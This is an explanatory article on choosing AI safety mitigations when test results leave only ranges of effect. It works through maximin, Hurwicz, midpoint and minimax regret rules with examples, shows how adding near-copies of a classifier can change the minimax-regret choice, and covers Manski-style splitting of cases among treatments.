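# Choosing safety mitigations when tests give only ranges: minimax regret and the effect of added options

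## How tests yield ranges, and how five rules choose between two mitigations

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing among options when the chooser knows only the lowest and highest effect each might have. The chooser works out how far each option could fall short of the best available one, then picks the option whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. Economists have applied the rule to medical treatment and climate policy, where people have to make decisions with incomplete evidence.

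Developers and regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) choose among mitigations, which are measures meant to reduce harm, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests or a check on who may use a model. Tests of these measures often leave a wide range of possible effects. The minimax regret rule still gives an answer, but because it compares every option with the best of those on offer, adding an option that nobody picks can change the choice among the rest. Decision theorists disagree about whether this counts against the rule.

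### What a test leaves open

Suppose a developer tests a new filter by making 1,000 attempts to get forbidden help from the model it protects. The filter blocks 600 attempts and 200 succeed. The graders cannot settle the remaining 200, perhaps because the transcript breaks off or the answer is too vague to show whether it would have helped anyone. The filter's block rate is 60 percent if all the unsettled attempts succeeded and 80 percent if the filter stopped them all, and the results are equally consistent with every rate in between.

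The arithmetic is general. Let g be the share of attempts that the graders could settle, b the block rate among those, and u the unknown block rate among the others. Then

true block rate = g × b + (1 − g) × u.

Here g is 0.8 and b is 0.75, so the block rate is 0.6 + 0.2u, where u can be anything from 0 to 1. The range is always as wide as the share of missing outcomes, here 20 percentage points. Manski (2026) derives the bound this way in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*. Economists call this partial identification, meaning that even unlimited data of the same kind would narrow the quantity only to a range.

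Many analysts would drop the 200 unsettled attempts and report 600 out of 800, or 75 percent. They would be assuming that the unsettled attempts resemble the settled ones, which is known as "missing at random". Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, accept this assumption for ideal randomised experiments and doubt it almost everywhere else. There is reason to doubt it for the filter too, because vague or broken-off answers may come from half-successful attacks. A weaker assumption is that the block rates of the two groups differ by a limited amount. If the block rate among unsettled attempts is within 15 points of the 75 percent among settled ones, the overall rate is between 72 and 78 percent. This range is much narrower than the one obtained without any assumption about the unsettled attempts, but it depends on the 15-point limit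 being correct.

Sampling error is a separate source of uncertainty, because the 1,000 attempts are only a sample of all the attempts people might make. At this sample size, the usual 95 percent margin is about 3 points at each end of the range. With 100,000 attempts, it would shrink to about 0.3 points. The developer would then know the ends of the range, 60 and 80 percent, more precisely, but still wouldn't know where the block rate lies between them. In an extreme example from Dominitz and Manski, 54.4 percent of respondents to a May 2024 American election poll preferred Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4 percent of the people approached had responded. Without assumptions about everyone else, support for Trump could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 99.4 percent. Calling more people at the same response rate would not have narrowed this range. Only better data or a credible assumption can do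 that. If a second panel of graders could settle 150 of the developer's 200 doubtful transcripts, for example, the width of the developer's range would fall from 20 points to 5.

Bounds can come from wrong grades as well as missing ones, particularly when a large language model (LLM) does the grading. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) shows how limits on a grader's error rates translate into limits on the rate it measures. If a grader catches every successful attack, wrongly flags up to 10 percent of blocked ones, and flags 25 percent of all attempts, the true success rate lies between 16.7 and 25 percent. Checking the grader against human judgement only partly solves the problem, because its error rates can depend on the transcripts it grades. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) therefore warns that error rates found with one AI agent do not generally carry over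 to another, and that an evaluator whose checks do not cover the new agent should report a set of values instead of a single number.

Bounds also arise when the people or tasks that matter most are missing from the study. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measured how much AI tools speed up experienced programmers. It randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of more than 800 tasks done by 57 developers. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18 percent less time among developers who had taken part in an earlier study (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and 4 percent less among new recruits (15 percent less to 9 percent more). But between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound on the true speed-up.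 Recruiting more developers on the same terms would not add the missing tasks.

### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that shows both kinds of uncertainty. The research organisation Active Site ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025 to measure how much LLMs help beginners with laboratory skills that people could also misuse. Of 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience, 77 could use the leading LLMs of the time and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. They worked without guidance on five laboratory tasks over 39 four-hour sessions, and the staff who judged their samples did not know which group each came from. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests,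 so the gap between the two groups gives a rough idea of how much help a safeguard could take away.

The main measure was completion of three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed them (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with LLMs cutting the success rate by about three quarters, or raising it to more than two and a half times the rate without them. The interval is wide mostly because of sampling error, which a larger trial would reduce. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 percent, but few people in either group succeeded.

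Dropout is harder to correct for. Twenty-five participants left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counts them as not completing the work. On the task of growing human cells, 53 of 77 participants with LLMs succeeded, compared with 42 of 76 without, a difference of 13.6 percentage points that narrowly misses statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 who attended throughout, 51 of 64 succeeded with LLMs and 40 of 64 without, which is a significant difference (P = 0.025). A regulator who acted only on significant results would therefore have acted if the analysis excluded the 25 dropouts, but not if it counted them as failures.

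The same counts yield a range like the one worked out for the filter. They imply that two of the dropouts in each group had succeeded at the cell task anyway. That leaves 11 people with LLMs and 10 without whose results under full attendance are unknown. If all 11 would have failed and all 10 would have succeeded, the advantage from LLMs shrinks to 0.4 points. In the opposite case, it grows to 27.9 points. For people who attend throughout, the effect on this task is therefore between roughly zero and 28 points, before any allowance for sampling error. Adding the usual 95 percent margin at each end widens the range to about −14 to +42. Ten times as many participants would remove most of that widening, but the range from zero to 28 would remain if they dropped out at the same rate.

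Someone deciding about a safeguard today has to allow for more than this, because the trial is only a stand-in for the situation they care about. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory protocol. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the odds of producing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those with AI as for those with only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Large gains in writing a plan evidently need not lead to large gains in the lab. One of the people who ran the Active Site trial writes in a post for METR (2026) that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate real-world effects. Many participants may have been slow to learn to use the models well; 40 percent of those with LLMs never uploaded an image. The models of mid-2025 are also well behind those now in use. Each of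 these gaps widens the range a decision maker can defend, and more data of the same kind would not close any of them.

### States, menus and regret

Suppose a developer must choose one of two mitigations, A and B. The effect of each is the harm it averts minus its cost, in points. The tests leave these ranges:

- A averts between 20 and 90 points of harm.
- B averts between 40 and 60.

A might be a new classifier whose test left many attempts unsettled, and B an access check with a longer record. The menu is the set of options the developer chooses from, here A and B. A state is one way the unknown facts could be, and it fixes the effect of every option. For example, in one state A averts 30 and B averts 55. The example assumes independent bounds, meaning that any value in A's range can occur with any value in B's.

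One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and strictly better in at least one. Almost all decision theorists agree that a chooser should discard a dominated option, at least when identifying it takes no effort. Here neither mitigation dominates, because B is better if A averts 20 and B averts 60, while A is better if A averts 90 and B averts 40. The developer therefore needs another rule, though Manski stresses that any such rule can at most make the choice reasonable, not optimal.

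Maximin, the most cautious of the well-known rules, picks the option with the best worst case. The statistician Abraham Wald studied it in a 1950 book. A could avert only 20 points, while B would avert at least 40, so maximin picks B. Maximax picks the option with the best best case, which is A, because it could avert 90. Each rule ignores one end of each range. For example, maximin would still pick B if A's upper bound rose from 90 to 900.

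*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* recounts the history of a compromise that the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951. The chooser gives a fixed weight to the best case and the rest to the worst case, then picks the option with the highest weighted average. With weight h on the best case, A scores 20 + 70h and B scores 40 + 20h. The scores are equal when h is 0.4, and A scores higher when h is above that. The difficulty is deciding what h should be. Given the same test results, a developer with h at 0.35 would choose B and a regulator with h at 0.45 would choose A, and the results could not settle their disagreement.

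A simpler rule compares midpoints. A's midpoint is 55 and B's is 50, so A again ranks higher. The midpoint is Hurwicz's score with a weight of one half. It is also the expected effect if all values in the range are equally likely, or under any other distribution symmetric about the middle. Justifying the rule by expected effect therefore requires probabilities that the evidence did not supply.

Minimax regret comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it in 1951 in a review of Wald's book. As Dominitz and Manski relate, Savage objected to the pessimism of looking only at worst cases. Savage's proposal keeps the idea of guarding against the worst but changes what counts as bad. The regret of an option in a given state is the effect of the best option on the menu in that state minus the effect of the option chosen. An outcome of 20 points is no cause for regret if nothing else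 would have done better, and an outcome of 60 is a serious loss if the alternative would have averted 90. In symbols, write w(c, s) for the effect of option c in state s. Then

regret of c in s = max over d of w(d, s) − w(c, s),

where d runs over every option on the menu, c included. An option's maximum regret is its largest regret over all possible states, and minimax regret picks the option whose maximum regret is smallest.

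The four extreme states are enough to find the maximum regret of A and B, because each option's regret is greatest when it performs at its worst and the other performs at its best.

| State | Best available | Regret of A | Regret of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A averts 20, B averts 40 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| A averts 20, B averts 60 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| A averts 90, B averts 40 | 90 | 0 | 50 |
| A averts 90, B averts 60 | 90 | 0 | 30 |

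A could avert up to 40 points less than B, and B could avert up to 50 points less than A. These are their maximum regrets, so minimax regret picks A, which has the smaller one. The five rules divide as follows.

| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin (higher is better) | 20 | 40 | B |
| Maximax (higher is better) | 90 | 60 | A |
| Hurwicz, weight h on the best case (higher is better) | 20 + 70h | 40 + 20h | A if h exceeds 0.4, B if h is below 0.4 |
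| Midpoint (higher is better) | 55 | 50 | A |
| Minimax regret (lower is better) | 40 | 50 | A |

### Why the midpoint decides when there are two options

It is no accident that minimax regret and the midpoint rule agree here. Write L and U for the lower and upper bounds of each option. The worst state for someone who has chosen A is the one in which A averts L<sub>A</sub> and B averts U<sub>B</sub>, so the maximum regret of A is U<sub>B</sub> − L<sub>A</sub>. By the same reasoning the maximum regret of B is U<sub>A</sub> − L<sub>B</sub>. Manski gives the resulting condition for two medical treatments. Minimax regret picks A when

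U<sub>B</sub> − L<sub>A</sub> < U<sub>A</sub> − L<sub>B</sub>.

Adding L<sub>A</sub> + L<sub>B</sub> to both sides turns this into

L<sub>B</sub> + U<sub>B</sub> < L<sub>A</sub> + U<sub>A</sub>,

and halving both sides leaves B's midpoint on the left and A's on the right. The option with the higher midpoint therefore always wins, and equal midpoints mean a tie. The result also holds when one range lies wholly above the other. In that case the upper option has a maximum regret of zero, and its midpoint is higher too.

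So a developer who uses minimax regret to avoid putting probabilities on the unknown effects will choose between two mitigations as if every value in each range were equally likely. Critics may find that suspicious, but a defender can reply that the developer compared possible losses and never claimed to know the probabilities.

The result also depends heavily on where the testers put the ends of a range. If A's lower bound were 10 instead of 20, both midpoints would be 50 and the two mitigations would tie. At 5, the rule would favour B. In practice, the lower bound for a new safeguard may rest on a judgement about how bad the ungraded cases could be, and that judgement could easily shift by 15 points. Unlike Hurwicz's rule, minimax regret doesn't require the developer to choose a weight for optimism, but it doesn't protect against badly drawn bounds.

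The minimax regret choice also depends on whether the two mitigations' effects can vary independently. Suppose the developer learns that A can reach 90 only in conditions that also bring B to 60, and that just three states are possible: A at 20 with B at 60, A at 90 with B at 60, and A at 20 with B at 40. The ranges and midpoints are the same as before, and A's maximum regret is still 40. But the state that made B look worst, with A at 90 and B at 40, is no longer possible, so B's maximum regret falls from 50 to 30 and B is now the minimax regret choice. Two mitigations that rely on the same technique could easily have linked effects, so a developer who knows only the separate ranges may lack a fact that would change the choice.

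These results assume that the developer chooses one mitigation for every case and that A and B are the only options. A developer who can use A for some cases and B for the rest has further possibilities. With two options, minimax regret only requires comparing the midpoint of each option's range. This is no longer enough when a third option is added, because that option may have the best effect in some states, which can raise the regrets of A and B by different amounts. Many decision theorists have wanted to rule out any such effect on the choice between A and B. Their condition, called independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that adding an option the chooser does not pick leave the choice among the others unchanged.

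## A near-copy of one mitigation joins the menu

The team that built mitigation A, the new classifier, might offer the developer a second version, A2, perhaps with the same training data but a different underlying model. In tests, A2 has the same range as A, 20 to 90 points of harm averted, while the range for B, the access check, is still 40 to 60. When A and B were the only options, A was the minimax regret choice because its maximum regret was 40 and B's was 50. Once A2 is added, the choice depends on how much the harm averted by A and A2 can differ in the same state, which can't be determined from their separate ranges.

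### An independent copy moves the choice to B

If the bounds are independent, A2 can take any value in its range whatever A does. A developer who chose A might then learn that it averted 20 points when A2 would have averted 90. This raises A's maximum regret from 40 to 70, and A2's is also 70 for the same reason. B's stays at 50, because its worst case is still averting 40 when A or A2 would have averted 90.

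| Option chosen | Most A could beat it by | Most A2 could beat it by | Most B could beat it by | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 70 | 40 | 70 |
| A2 | 70 | – | 40 | 70 |
| B | 50 | 50 | – | 50 |

B now has the smallest maximum regret, so the choice moves from A to B even though the developer doesn't pick the added option, A2. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. B wins when all three options are available, even though it loses to both A and A2 in pairwise comparisons, with a maximum regret of 50 against 40 each time. A and A2 tie with each other.

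Pairwise choices can also form a cycle, as Anderson and Zachary (2022) show by example in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*. Suppose there are three options and three states. X averts 20, 10 and 0 points in the three states, Y averts 0, 20 and 10, and Z averts 10, 0 and 20. X could avert 20 more points than Y but at most 10 fewer, so minimax regret prefers X to Y. By the same arithmetic it prefers Y to Z, and Z to X. Such a cycle requires options whose effects are linked across states, because under independent bounds the option with the higher midpoint wins every pair.

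### Copies that move with the original

Suppose instead that A2 is the same classifier running on different hardware, and that its effect equals A's in every state. A2 then never does better than A, so adding it doesn't change the regret of A or B in any state. A and A2 each have a maximum regret of 40, B still has 50, and the developer picks either version of the classifier. This copy has the same range as the independent one, but it does not affect how A and B rank.

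Most real variants would fall in between. Let d be the largest possible difference between A and A2 in any one state. B could still beat A by 40 points. A2 could beat A by d points, which happens when A averts 20 and A2 averts 20 + d. A and A2 therefore each have a maximum regret equal to the larger of 40 and d.

| Largest difference d | Maximum regret of A and of A2 | Maximum regret of B | Choice |
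|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 50 | A or A2 |
| 30 | 40 | 50 | A or A2 |
| 45 | 45 | 50 | A or A2 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | three-way tie |
| 60 | 60 | 50 | B |
| 70 | 70 | 50 | B |

The choice switches to B only when d exceeds 50 points out of a possible 70. Two versions of one classifier seem unlikely to differ by that much if they share most of their design. But a developer who treats their separate ranges as independent has in effect set d at 70.

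The limit needs to hold in only one direction. Suppose the testers know that A2 is never worse than A, but not how much better it might be. A could still fall 70 points short of A2. But B could beat A2 by up to 40 points, and no option could beat it by more, so A2 has a maximum regret of 40 and the developer picks it. The developer would pick B only if A might fall more than 50 points short of A2 and A2 might also fall more than 50 points short of A. Analysts can add such rankings to a model that already contains ranges, as *Value of agreement in decision analysis* (2020) does with group members' rankings of the options.

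Voting theory has a related requirement, independence of clones. As *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) explains it, running many similar candidates must not affect the result of an election. Clones are candidates whom every voter ranks next to each other. If each state is treated as a voter, the independent A2 is not a clone of A. A state could turn the choice against A only if A2 beats A by more than 50 points. That requires A to avert less than 40 and A2 more than 70, so B always ranks between them in such a state. A and A2 are copies only in that the testers know equally little about both.

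### How an added option changes maximum regret

The results for A2 are instances of general ones. The maximum regret of an option c involves two maximums, one over the menu and one over the states. Since it doesn't matter in which order one takes them, one can begin with each rival d separately and find the most by which it could beat c:

lead(d, c) = max over s of [w(d, s) − w(c, s)].

The largest of these leads is then the maximum regret:

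maximum regret of c = max over d of lead(d, c).

This form is well established. *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty* (Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes, 2024) uses a version in which the unknown is a set of probabilities, and describes it as the most one could lose by keeping an option instead of swapping it for another. Software that learns a user's preferences by asking questions also uses this form, as in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012).

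When a new option z joins the menu, c gains one more rival, so

new maximum regret of c = the larger of its old maximum regret and lead(z, c).

Adding an option can therefore never lower another option's maximum regret. It raises the maximum regret of an option c only if the new option could beat c by more than any existing option could. The independent A2 could beat A by 70, so A's maximum regret rose from 40 to 70. It could beat B by 50, but A could already do that, so B's maximum regret stayed the same. Similarly, Zachary (2016) shows in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty* that removing an option changes the regrets in a state if that option was the best one in that state.

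Adding a dominated option has no effect, because the option that dominates it can already do at least as well against c. Gulko and Leung (2015) point out in *Maximin Safety* that real people often behave differently. In an experiment they recount, 64 percent of 106 people kept $6 in cash and 36 percent swapped it for a good pen. When the experimenters also offered an ugly pen to another 115 people, only 2 percent took it, but the share choosing the good pen rose to 46 percent. Minimax regret cannot produce this decoy effect if everyone agrees that the ugly pen is worse. The A2 case shows the opposite effect, since the similar option hurts the original because it might turn out to be better.

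Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is the single best in at least one state, someone can design a new option that makes minimax regret pick the original one. The new option has to be outstanding in that state and poor in every other. Suppose an option C joins the menu of A and B, and averts 110 points if A averts 20 and B averts 60, and nothing otherwise. C could beat A by 90 and B by 50, and could fall 90 short of A, so B wins. A new option can also move the choice back to A. B wins on the menu of A, the independent A2 and B, but A would win if we added an option that averts 160 points when A averts 90, A2 averts 20 and B averts 40, and nothing otherwise. No actual safeguard is likely to look like this. But Anderson and Zachary worry that people who propose options to a planner could exploit the rule, and the proof shows that they would have ample opportunity to do so.

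A limit on how far the newcomer can differ from something already on the menu removes most of that room. Suppose z stays within d points of an existing option e in every state. Its effect is then never more than w(e, s) + d, so for any option c,

lead(z, c) ≤ lead(e, c) + d.

The maximum regret of c is already at least lead(e, c), so adding z can raise it by at most d. Adding z lowers no option's maximum regret, so the gap between any two options can narrow by at most d. The gap between A and B is 10 points, so a near-copy of either that stays within 10 points of its original cannot put B ahead of A.

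For A2 the actual threshold was 50, much higher than this guarantee. A2 has the same range as A, so it doesn't raise B's maximum regret, and it raises A's only once d exceeds 40, the number of points by which B could already beat A. Other near-copies can have a threshold as low as the general limit. Suppose B2 is a variant of B that always stays within 15 points of it and so could avert anything from 25 to 75. B2 could beat A by 55 points, which raises A's maximum regret from 40 to 55. B's stays at 50 and B2's is 65, so the choice moves from A to B with d at only 15. If B2 instead had B's range of 40 to 60, it could beat A by no more than B could, and A would still be chosen even if B and B2 were fully independent.

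### When minimax regret turns into maximin

Under independent bounds there is a simpler way to see why copying A has so much more effect than copying B. As with two options, the worst state for any option has it at its lower bound and every rival at its upper bound. Researchers in optimisation have long used this fact for problems in which each item has a range of possible costs; *Benchmarking Problems for Robust Discrete Optimization* (2022) applies it to choosing a fixed number of items from a list, and *Linear Objective Problems* (2026) calls it well known. For a choice of one mitigation, it gives

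maximum regret of c = highest upper bound among c's rivals − lower bound of c,

or zero if that is negative.

Let m be the option with the highest upper bound on the menu, U₁, and let U₂ be the next highest upper bound. Every other option is compared with m, so its maximum regret is U₁ minus its own lower bound. Minimax regret ranks these other options by their lower bounds alone, as maximin does. The maximum regret of m is U₂ − L<sub>m</sub>, where L<sub>m</sub> is its lower bound, so minimax regret ranks m against the others as if its lower bound were higher by U₁ − U₂.

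When the bounds are independent, minimax regret works like maximin, except that the option with the highest upper bound gets a bonus equal to the gap between that bound and the next highest. A's upper bound is 90 and B's is 60, so A gets a bonus of 30. Added to A's lower bound of 20, this gives 50, which is higher than B's lower bound of 40, so the rule chooses A. Adding the independent A2, whose upper bound is also 90, reduces the bonus to zero. The rule then chooses B, because its lower bound of 40 is higher than A's 20.

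The general result follows directly. Add an independent copy of the option with the highest upper bound, and every option on the menu then has some rival whose upper bound is U₁. The maximum regret of each option c is

U₁ − L<sub>c</sub>,

and the smallest of these belongs to the option with the highest lower bound. Minimax regret now gives the same choice as maximin, and indeed the same ranking of the whole menu. A third or fourth copy would change nothing further, since the head start has already gone. Manski remarks that the two rules agree only in certain special cases, and this is one that a developer could bring about without meaning to.

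A new option can reduce A's head start without being a copy. Suppose an option C could avert anything from 0 to 75 points, independently of A and B. Its midpoint of 37.5 is well below theirs, and the developer would never pick it, but adding it cuts A's head start from 30 points to 15. A then scores 35 against B's 40, so the developer switches to B. Any independent new option with an upper bound above 70 would also stop the developer from choosing A, though one with a high enough lower bound would itself be chosen.

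Minimax regret can also reduce to maximin without an added option. If the evidence on several new safeguards is so thin that testers cannot rule out near-complete success for any of them, their upper bounds will be almost equal. The safeguard with the highest upper bound will then gain almost no advantage from it, and a developer who applies minimax regret and assumes independence will in practice be using maximin. This matters to anyone who chose minimax regret because maximin considers only worst cases. Anderson and Zachary compared the two rules on randomly generated problems with three options, two equally likely scenarios, and costs drawn at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.3429 when they minimised the worst cost, which is maximin for costs, and 0.3286 when they minimised the worst regret. A shared upper bound would remove this small advantage.

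*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) deliberately uses the same mechanism in a proof. It adds a set of options that nobody will choose, each worth zero in one state and a large negative amount in all the others, so that the best available result is zero in every state. Regret then equals the loss from the chosen option, and the proof can treat a problem about regret as a problem about losses. An independent copy only ensures that the best result on the menu is U₁ in each option's worst state, but that is enough for the mechanism to work.

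### Rules that look at each option alone

Adding A2 does not change how any of the other rules ranks A and B. Maximin, maximax, Hurwicz's rule and the midpoint rule all give A2 the same score as A and leave the scores of A and B unchanged, whether A2 is a tied copy or an independent one.

This is because each of these scores depends only on the option's own lower and upper bounds. *Preference Programming*, Salo and Hämäläinen's review of methods for choosing with incomplete information, makes the same distinction. It groups maximax, maximin and midpoints as rules based on the range of values each option may take. It puts minimax regret, described as "maximum loss of value", in a separate group based on differences between pairs of options. The review traces several such rules to PRIME, the method Salo and Hämäläinen (2001) presented in *Preference Ratios in Multiattribute Evaluation (PRIME)*.

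The contrast holds in more general settings, including ones where the chooser has a set of probabilities for the unknown facts. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) describes a player who minimises regret and is indifferent between three actions, u, m and c. When u is removed, the player chooses c over m. Removing u would never change how a player who maximised the lowest expected payoff ranked c and m, because that ranking does not depend on u.

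Such reversals also occur in the analytic hierarchy process, a widely used method for ranking options on several criteria. Analysts rescale the scores across the whole menu, so a new option can change the scores of all the others. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) lists adding an almost identical option among the known causes of a changed ranking, and credits the point to Belton and Gear and to Saari.

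A developer who wants a ranking that doesn't change when options are added could therefore use midpoints, which give the same answer as minimax regret for two options and don't depend on the rest of the menu. Salo and Hämäläinen offer some support for this, reporting that in simulations, rules based on central values tended to lose less on average than the alternatives, though the result rested on assumptions such as no correlation between the options. However, midpoints, like the other rules that use only separate ranges, cannot reflect anything the developer learns about how two options compare in the same state.

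### Bounding differences instead of levels

A developer who stays with minimax regret needs the testers to report the largest possible difference between A and A2, as well as the three separate ranges. With ranges of 20 to 90, 20 to 90 and 40 to 60, minimax regret could pick either the classifier or the access check, depending on that difference. Testers can often bound the difference much more tightly than the effect of either mitigation alone.

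An example in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) shows how large the gain can be. Someone chooses among six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28 and 70 percent. Bet 1 pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails. Bet 6 pays 4.1 on heads and loses 0.3 on tails. The expected payoff of bet 1 is between 1.12 and 2.80, and that of bet 6 is between 0.93 and 2.78. These ranges overlap almost completely, so comparing them gives no reason to discard bet 6. But both bets depend on the same coin. If p is the chance of heads, bet 1's expected payoff is higher by 0.3 − 0.4p, which is between 0.02 and 0.19 for every chance the evidence allows, so bet 6 can be discarded.

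For two versions of a filter, a shared set of test cases is the equivalent of the shared coin. The filter described earlier blocked 600 of 1,000 attempts and let 200 succeed, and the other 200 were left unsettled. If a second version gives the same totals on different attempts, the developer knows only that both block rates are between 60 and 80 percent, so one version could be 20 points better than the other.

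Now suppose the testers put the same 1,000 recorded answers through both versions, with these results:

- Both versions block the same 580 answers.
- Both let through the same 200 harmful answers.
- Both let through the same 180 answers that the graders could not settle.
- The first version blocks 20 doubtful answers that the second lets through.
- The second version blocks 20 other doubtful answers that the first lets through.

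The graders still don't know whether the 180 shared doubtful answers would have helped an attacker, but this no longer affects the comparison because each of those answers counts the same way for both versions. The versions can differ only on the remaining 40. If all 20 answers that only the second version blocked were harmful and the 20 that only the first version blocked were harmless, the second version is better by 20 attempts in 1,000, or 2 percentage points. In the opposite case, it is worse by 2 points. Each block rate still has a range 20 points wide, but the difference between them is at most 2 points in either direction. The usual 95 percent margin for sampling error adds about 1 point to that limit.

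To apply this to A and A2, suppose that A's whole range of 20 to 90 points of harm averted comes from those 20 percentage points, so that each is worth 3.5 points of harm. A difference of 2 percentage points then makes d equal to 7, or about 10 with sampling error included. This is far below 50, so the developer can add A2 to the menu without affecting the choice between A and B, even though the graders have not settled any more answers.

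The limit applies only to attempts like those in the test. Attackers who learn which version is in use may find a weakness specific to it, which recorded answers cannot show. A developer should therefore allow for a larger d than the test gives. In this example, B would become the choice only if attackers produced a gap of more than 50 points between the two versions. With a different rival, that threshold could be much lower. If B's lower bound were 48 instead of 40, its maximum regret would be 42, and the choice would reverse once d exceeded 42.

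Comparing options by their differences takes more calculation. With n options, there are 2n lower and upper bounds but n² − n leads of one option over another. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) gives the n² − n count for a similar rule based on differences. Both counts are 6 for three options, but ten options have 20 bounds and 90 leads. Testing need not grow at the same rate, because all 90 leads can be calculated from one set of results if the ten options are tested on the same cases.

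All this assumes that the developer must use the same option for every case. Copies affect the calculation differently when the developer can divide the cases among several options. Stoye (2006) solved this allocation problem for any finite number of medical treatments in *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Incomplete Data and Many Treatments*.

The leads also show which further tests are worth running. Methods such as *RIGA* (2023) keep collecting information until the smallest maximum regret on the menu drops below a preset tolerance. When A, A2 and B are treated as independent, the smallest maximum regret is B's, at 50. Showing that A and A2 never differ by more than 40 points lowers it to 40. Narrowing the difference between A and A2 even more would not lower it further, because B could still beat either of them by 40. The next test should therefore compare the classifier with the access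 check.

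## Treatments with missing outcome data: dividing a population among options

A developer who must use one mitigation everywhere can only pick the one with the smallest maximum regret. A health authority can usually give one treatment to some patients and another to the rest. The economist Charles Manski has worked on this problem since 2000. When the chooser can divide the cases, near-copies affect the minimax-regret choice differently, and in one respect more strangely.

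### The planner's problem

Manski calls the decision maker a planner. The planner has results from a trial of two treatments and must decide what share of future patients gets each. Suppose the trial team lost touch with 20 percent of the patients in each group. Among the rest, the new treatment cured 60 percent and the old one 50 percent. As with the filter's unsettled attempts, the missing patients leave a range for each true cure rate: 48 to 68 percent for the new treatment and 40 to 60 percent for the old one. The ranges overlap, so the planner can't tell which treatment is better.

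In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, Manski (2009) uses an invented disease, x-pox, to explain the case for dividing a population between two treatments. Everyone in a community will catch x-pox, and everyone who goes untreated will die. One of the two treatments works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. If the health agency gives everyone the same treatment, either the whole community survives or nobody does. If it gives each treatment to half the people, exactly half survive. Manski compares splitting the community, a hedge unavailable to a single patient, to an investor holding both stocks and bonds. He thinks one can reasonably argue for either splitting the community or giving everyone the same treatment.

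Minimax regret favours the even split. If everyone gets the same treatment, the agency could lose the whole community when the other treatment would have saved it. With the split, the agency loses half the community whichever treatment works.

### Deriving the split

The same reasoning works for mitigations A (20 to 90 points of harm averted) and B (40 to 60) if the developer can use A for some cases and B for the others. Let p be the share of cases that get A. Two states matter:

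- If A averts 20 and B averts 60, every case given A falls 40 points short of what B would have done. The regret is 40p.
- If A averts 90 and B averts 40, every case given B falls 50 points short of what A would have done. The regret is 50(1 − p).

Raising p increases the regret in one state and reduces it in the other. The larger of the two is therefore smallest when they are equal:

40p = 50(1 − p), so p = 5/9.

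A gets five ninths of the cases and B gets four ninths. The maximum regret is 200/9, or 22.2 points, compared with 40 if the developer used only A and 50 if it used only B. Manski gives the general formula for two options whose ranges overlap:

share of A = (U<sub>A</sub> − L<sub>B</sub>) / [(U<sub>A</sub> − L<sub>B</sub>) + (U<sub>B</sub> − L<sub>A</sub>)].

In the medical trial, the new treatment could be up to 28 percentage points better than the old one and up to 12 points worse. The planner therefore gives it to 28/40, or 70 percent, of the patients. This falls at most 8.4 points short of the best possible cure rate, while giving everyone the new treatment could fall 12 points short.

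The option with the higher midpoint always gets more than half the cases, so the split favours the option that minimax regret would pick if the developer could choose only one. But the split changes more gradually as the bounds change. If A's lower bound were 5 instead of 20, a developer choosing only one mitigation would have to switch from A to B, while one who could split would only cut A's share from 56 to 48 percent. This is an advantage when the lower bound depends on judgement about ungraded cases.

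None of the other rules considered so far would split the cases here. Maximin still gives every case to B, because each case moved to A lowers the worst possible result. A developer who put probabilities on the states and maximised the expected effect would also use a single mitigation, since a mixture's expected effect is a weighted average of the two mitigations' expected effects and can't exceed the higher one. The splitting formula therefore comes from the way minimax regret balances two possible mistakes, which Manski describes as choosing A when B is better and choosing B when A is better. Using only one option rules out one of these mistakes but leaves the other at its full size.

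### With three treatments, everyone may get the same one

Stoye extended Manski's solution to any finite number of treatments and found that adding options need not lead to more hedging. With three or more treatments, none of them dominated, minimax regret may give every patient the same one. Stoye calls this the paper's most interesting finding, because splitting patients among treatments had been the most noticeable feature of the two-treatment case.

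Independent copies of A show how this can happen. The following calculation, which is not Stoye's, uses the ranges for A and B and assumes independent bounds. Because the copies have identical ranges, the developer does best to give them equal shares.

Suppose there are k such classifiers, counting the original, and together they get a share q of the cases. If one of the classifiers turns out best, the worst state has that classifier averting 90 points, all the others averting 20 and B averting 40. The regret is

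50 + 20q − 70q/k.

If B turns out best, the worst state has B averting 60 and every classifier averting 20. The regret is

40q.

The developer picks the q that makes the larger of these as small as possible.

| Classifiers with A's range | Share of all classifiers together | Share of each classifier | Share of B | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/9 | 5/9 | 4/9 | 22.2 |
| 2 | 10/11 | 5/11 | 1/11 | 36.4 |
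| 3 | all | 1/3 | none | 46.7 |
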